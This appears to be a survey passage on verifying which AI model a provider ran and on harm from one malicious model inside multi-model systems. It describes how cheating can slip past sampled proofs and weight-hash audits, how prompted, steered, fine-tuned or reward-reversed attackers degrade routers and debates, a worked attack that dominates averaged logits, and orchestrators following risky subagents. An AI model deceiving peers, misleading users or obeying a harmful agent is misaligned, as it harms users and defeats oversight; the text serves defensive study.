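*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for closed models that run normally, with rounding errors allowed within set limits. The system checks only random parts of the computation. If at least half of the work is wrong, each check has at most a 50% chance of missing it, and the probability that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that could try 2⁶⁴ times would still have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection, or one in two trillion.

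The guarantee doesn't cover cheating below the threshold. Song says that with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% means proofs need about 6.6 times the computing resources. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, although an ordinary processor can check a proof of the same size in about 10 milliseconds. Song also hasn't yet proved that the faster version used for that measurement keeps everything secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters, but its checks can also miss errors outside the sampled parts.

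Attestation adds much less overhead. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an Nvidia H100 with and without a TEE. With 64 requests at once, the TEE reduced tokens per second by 2.9%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. If much larger models slow down as little, there is less reason to leave the large model outside the TEE, as CoTrust does.

The signed statement covers the software and a hash of the weights, a code that changes if the file does. Users also need evidence that the hash belongs to the model the provider advertised. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that this evidence is hard to provide for compressed models, because compressing the same original on different processors can produce slightly different files. An auditor who allows for these differences could miss tampering with a small share of the weights, about 0.02% to 0.2%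 for one common 4-bit format.

Attestation also moves the user's trust to the chip maker. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says it is unclear whether the necessary security assumptions are acceptable. The weakness Hornetz and colleagues found lets an operator read prompts but doesn't by itself let them swap the model, so a TEE could fail to protect privacy and still provide useful evidence of which model ran.

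| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on text | A different model, if it answers enough requests; 8-bit copies mostly pass | Many queries | Nothing new, but most tests need public weights or a trusted reference |
| Token probabilities | Small changes to the model, with some false alarms | Running the promised model | Weights and probabilities |
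| Recomputing samples | 4-bit copies, within about 300 tokens | One pass through the model per checked answer | Weights, and a seed if the choices are random |
| Cryptographic proofs | Cheating above a set threshold | Minutes per proof, even for a tiny model | A commitment to the weights |
| Hardware attestation | A change in the attested software or weights | A slowdown of 3% to 16% in one test | Hashes, and software that others can inspect |

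### Why the right model can still give a wrong answer

These methods all check which model ran, but none checks whether its answer is true. If the promised model gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a valid proof shows only that the promised model made the mistake. Song also excludes the accuracy of outside tools from the guarantee, so a model that reads a false web page can repeat the error in a fully verified answer. Users still need a checker or a reliable source to know whether the answer is right.

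In PRISM, a provider's proof that it ran the promised model would cover even less of what the user reads. It could show that this model wrote an outline for a trip to Bibury Town with a friend called Monday, but it wouldn't cover the next step, in which the small model on the device writes the answer about New York.

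## One malicious model among several that cooperate

A provider's proof that it ran the promised model doesn't help if that model is malicious. Systems that combine models from several developers run this risk because any developer could have trained its model to give wrong or dangerous answers. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one malicious model among six did the most harm when a router could send it whole questions. Those six models were all the same size, but other tests show that a small deceptive model can also mislead a larger one. Majority voting offers limited protection because models tend to make the same mistakes.

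### Five honest models and a sixth

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different material, such as mathematics and Python programming. They then added a sixth copy and made it malicious in one of four ways:

- Prompting added instructions to act deceitfully and answer some questions wrongly.
- Activation steering shifted the model's activations towards a pattern linked to invented facts while it was running.
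- Fine-tuning trained it on wrong or unsafe answers.
- Reinforcement learning normally trains a model towards answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers reversed the scores, so bad answers earned the most.

The researchers tested two methods for each of four kinds of cooperation: routing, text exchange, score combination and weight merging. In text exchange, the models debate or give each other feedback, and revise their answers over three rounds. In score combination, the system either averages the models' logits or pushes the best model's logits further away from the worst model's. In weight merging, a developer combines the models' parameters into one new model. The researchers tested score combination and weight merging with only the fine-tuned attacker and the one trained by reinforcement learning.

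They ran ten tests, two each for safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions. Scores fell by an average of 7.94% on safety and 7.12% on reasoning, relative to the system without a malicious member. The safety average combines a 22.05% fall on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it shouldn't fulfil, with a rise of about 6% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. In reasoning, scores fell by 11.15% on school mathematics and 3.11% on problems about networks.

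One router's SafetyBench score rose from 51.5% to 77.7% after the researchers added a malicious model that scored only 37.7% by itself. The rise probably came from a change in how the router divided questions among the honest models, not from the added model's malice. Some of the losses may also be side effects of adding a model.

### Where one member does the most harm

The table shows the change in each system's average score across the ten tests, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The paper's own figures for the worst cases differ slightly: it reports a 35% loss for GraphRouter, compared with 33% in the table.

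| Arrangement | Prompted | Steered | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by a language model | 0% | −19% | −9% | −14% |
| Routing by GraphRouter, a small neural network | −3% | −33% | −14% | −12% |
| Debate | −3% | −3% | −6% | −2% |
| Feedback | −2% | −3% | −7% | +11% |
| Averaging logits | not tested | not tested | +3% | +3% |
| Contrasting best and worst logits | not tested | not tested | −4% | −7% |
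| Greedy merging | not tested | not tested | 0% | +1% |
| DARE-TIES merging | not tested | not tested | −2% | −5% |

A malicious model harms routers most because the chosen model writes the whole answer and no other model reads it. The steered model scored close to zero on eight of the ten tests on its own. GraphRouter's mathematics score fell from 73.8% to 26.0% with this model in the group. If the other models were as accurate as before, the router must have sent the steered model about two-thirds of the questions.

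The fine-tuned attackers are a more realistic threat, because an owner would notice a model that fails almost everything. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each of the five subjects tested. When tested alone, the programming attacker scored 81.5% on one programming test, slightly above the original Qwen model's 80.3%. On the other programming test, it scored only 72.1%, while the original scored 93.6%. An owner who used only the first test might have accepted the attacker.

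In a debate, the honest models can ignore a bad answer. Averaging limits each model's influence over each token. Greedy merging adds models from best to worst and keeps only those that improve the merged result, which filters out most bad ones. But a small average loss can hide a large loss on a single test. The contrast method's mathematics score fell from 56.5% to 22.0% when the malicious model was trained by reinforcement learning.

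Averaging logits would also protect much less against an attacker who exploits the arithmetic. Suppose five honest models each give "Sorry" a logit 2 points higher than "Sure", and a malicious sixth puts "Sure" 40 points ahead. "Sure" then leads by an average of (40 − 10) / 6 = 5 points and gets a probability of over 99%. Averaging probabilities instead would limit it to about 27%, because no model can contribute more than a sixth of the total. Yang and colleagues didn't test this attack and acknowledge that real attackers may be more adaptive than theirs.

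More malicious members do more damage. With five in the group, scores fell by 88.0% on CocoNot and 58.9% on school mathematics.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with five models from different developers, but these also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results for routing should also apply when a small model is paired with a large one, since a router that picks a malicious small model returns that model's answer however capable the large model is. The results for text exchange may not apply, because a much larger model might recognise a small one's false arguments.

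### Removing the suspect

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of remedy, both only in systems that route queries or exchange text. In the first, models that exchange text vote to exclude a suspect, and routers sometimes pick their second-choice model. In the second, an outside supervisor scores each model's first answer and disables the lowest-scoring models. The supervisor was either an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model acting as a judge or a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

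The supervisor needs an answer from every model, but it doesn't need the correct answers, the models' parameters or any knowledge of the attack. If it checks every question this way, a router has to run all six models instead of one, so routing no longer saves money.

With the remedies, systems reached an average of 95.31% of their initial performance, or 96.8% with a supervisor. This measure divides the new score by the original one and seems to count anything above the original as 100%. Calculated the same way, the attacked systems were already at about 84% without any remedy, so the remedies undid roughly 70% of the damage.

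Yang and colleagues don't report how often a supervisor removes an honest model. A rule that drops the lowest scorers will remove an honest model if every model is honest, or if the malicious one writes more convincing answers. The test also made detection easier, because the researchers had trained one of the attackers on the same reward model's scores, reversed. That attacker had learned to write answers that the reward model scores badly, whereas a real attacker would try to score well.

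Safety was the hardest to restore. Recovery on CocoNot averaged 89.2% and fell to 75% in the worst case. When models exchanged feedback with the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, every remedy lowered the CocoNot score slightly further. The language-model router's programming score fell from 83.6% without a remedy to 72.1% when it chose at random between its top two models. Yang and colleagues consider full resistance to malicious models an open problem.

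### A small deceiver and a larger model

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested models of unequal size. In their system, three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the second set of answers. The researchers instructed one of the three models that write the second set to argue for false conclusions.

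The system's score on open-ended questions was how often a judge preferred its answer to GPT-4's. With a 70B Llama 3.1 model as the aggregator, making a 405B member deceptive instead of truthful lowered the score by 11.3 percentage points, from 49.2% to 37.9%, about what the 70B model achieves alone. Making an 8B member deceptive lowered it by 7.0 points, more than half as much, even though the 405B model is about 50 times larger.

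A larger aggregator reduced the loss of accuracy in a multiple-choice reading test. The aggregator couldn't see the text and had to rely on the other models, which had the right answer. When one of them argued against that answer, accuracy fell from 98% to 72% with an 8B aggregator and only from 99% to 92% with a 405B one. But a larger aggregator didn't reduce the loss on the open-ended questions.

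The damage was greatest when each member had only part of the text, where a single deceiver reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3% with Mixtral 8x22B as the aggregator. Wolf and colleagues' defence that needs the least computation sorts the second set of answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. This raised accuracy to 82%. With three answers, the smaller group always contains one answer, so the defence discards an honest answer whenever there is no deceiver. It also fails if the deceivers are in the majority.

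### Large models that delegate work

An orchestrator is a model that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other models, called subagents. A large orchestrator can often make up for weak but honest subagents. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a 7B model supervised two 3B models on search tasks. The system performed almost as well as one with three 7B models and cost 41.8% less to run. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of model sizes for managing buildings and found that the orchestrator's ability mattered far more than the subagents'.

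Central checking also limits accidental errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when models worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. None of these three results involved an attacker.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each orchestrator four subagents, one of which pursued a risky goal, such as running a cleaning script that deletes too much. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 systems. More capable orchestrators didn't reliably do better. In one set of tests, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.1% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, but 92.0% for Kimi K3. The main results combine subagents that were smaller than, equal to and larger than the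 orchestrator, so they don't isolate the effect of a small subagent.

Even when the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, no contradicting evidence emerged in 48.8% of tasks. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it changed course afterwards.

The orchestrators also relied on labels showing which subagents belonged to their own model family. When the labels were correct, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks. Reversing them raised this to 74.6%. As a defence, Mao and colleagues tried proving that the labels were genuine, but harmful outcomes increased in all three software environments tested, though barely in one. They attribute this to proof making a label more convincing. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although harmful outcomes still rose slightly in two of the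 three environments. The researchers tested these defences with only one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3.

Honest but weaker models can also mislead a stronger one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with others. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 4B judge working alone was right 87.8% of the time, but the best mixed panel in which it debated two smaller judges was right 84.5% of the time. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), outnumbered models usually failed to correct a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Flash-Lite in 3.6%.

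### How much a majority vote helps

Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three instead always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time. The vote is then less accurate than a single honest model. With five voters, one malicious model reduces accuracy from 94.2% to 81.9%. A system with only one large model and one small one has no majority when they disagree.

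Adding voters helps less if they share errors, as models often do. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimate how strongly the scores of two models are correlated. For open models from different families, the correlation ρ averaged about 0.6. If each voter is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, even an unlimited number of voters leaves an error rate of

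$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate is about 14%, compared with 10.4% for three independent voters. Asking the same model several times hardly helped, because its errors were almost perfectly correlated.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a simpler rule, based on the correlation γ between the votes themselves. For the spread of the vote, *n* voters are worth

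$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

In practice, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

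Li and Hai suggest setting the number of votes required according to how serious each kind of mistake is, instead of always requiring a majority. In their tests, this reduced losses by about 16%, and most of the reduction came from accounting for the seriousness of mistakes, not from modelling shared errors. For dangerous actions, an owner might require every model to approve. One malicious model then can't get a harmful action approved alone, but it can block every useful one.
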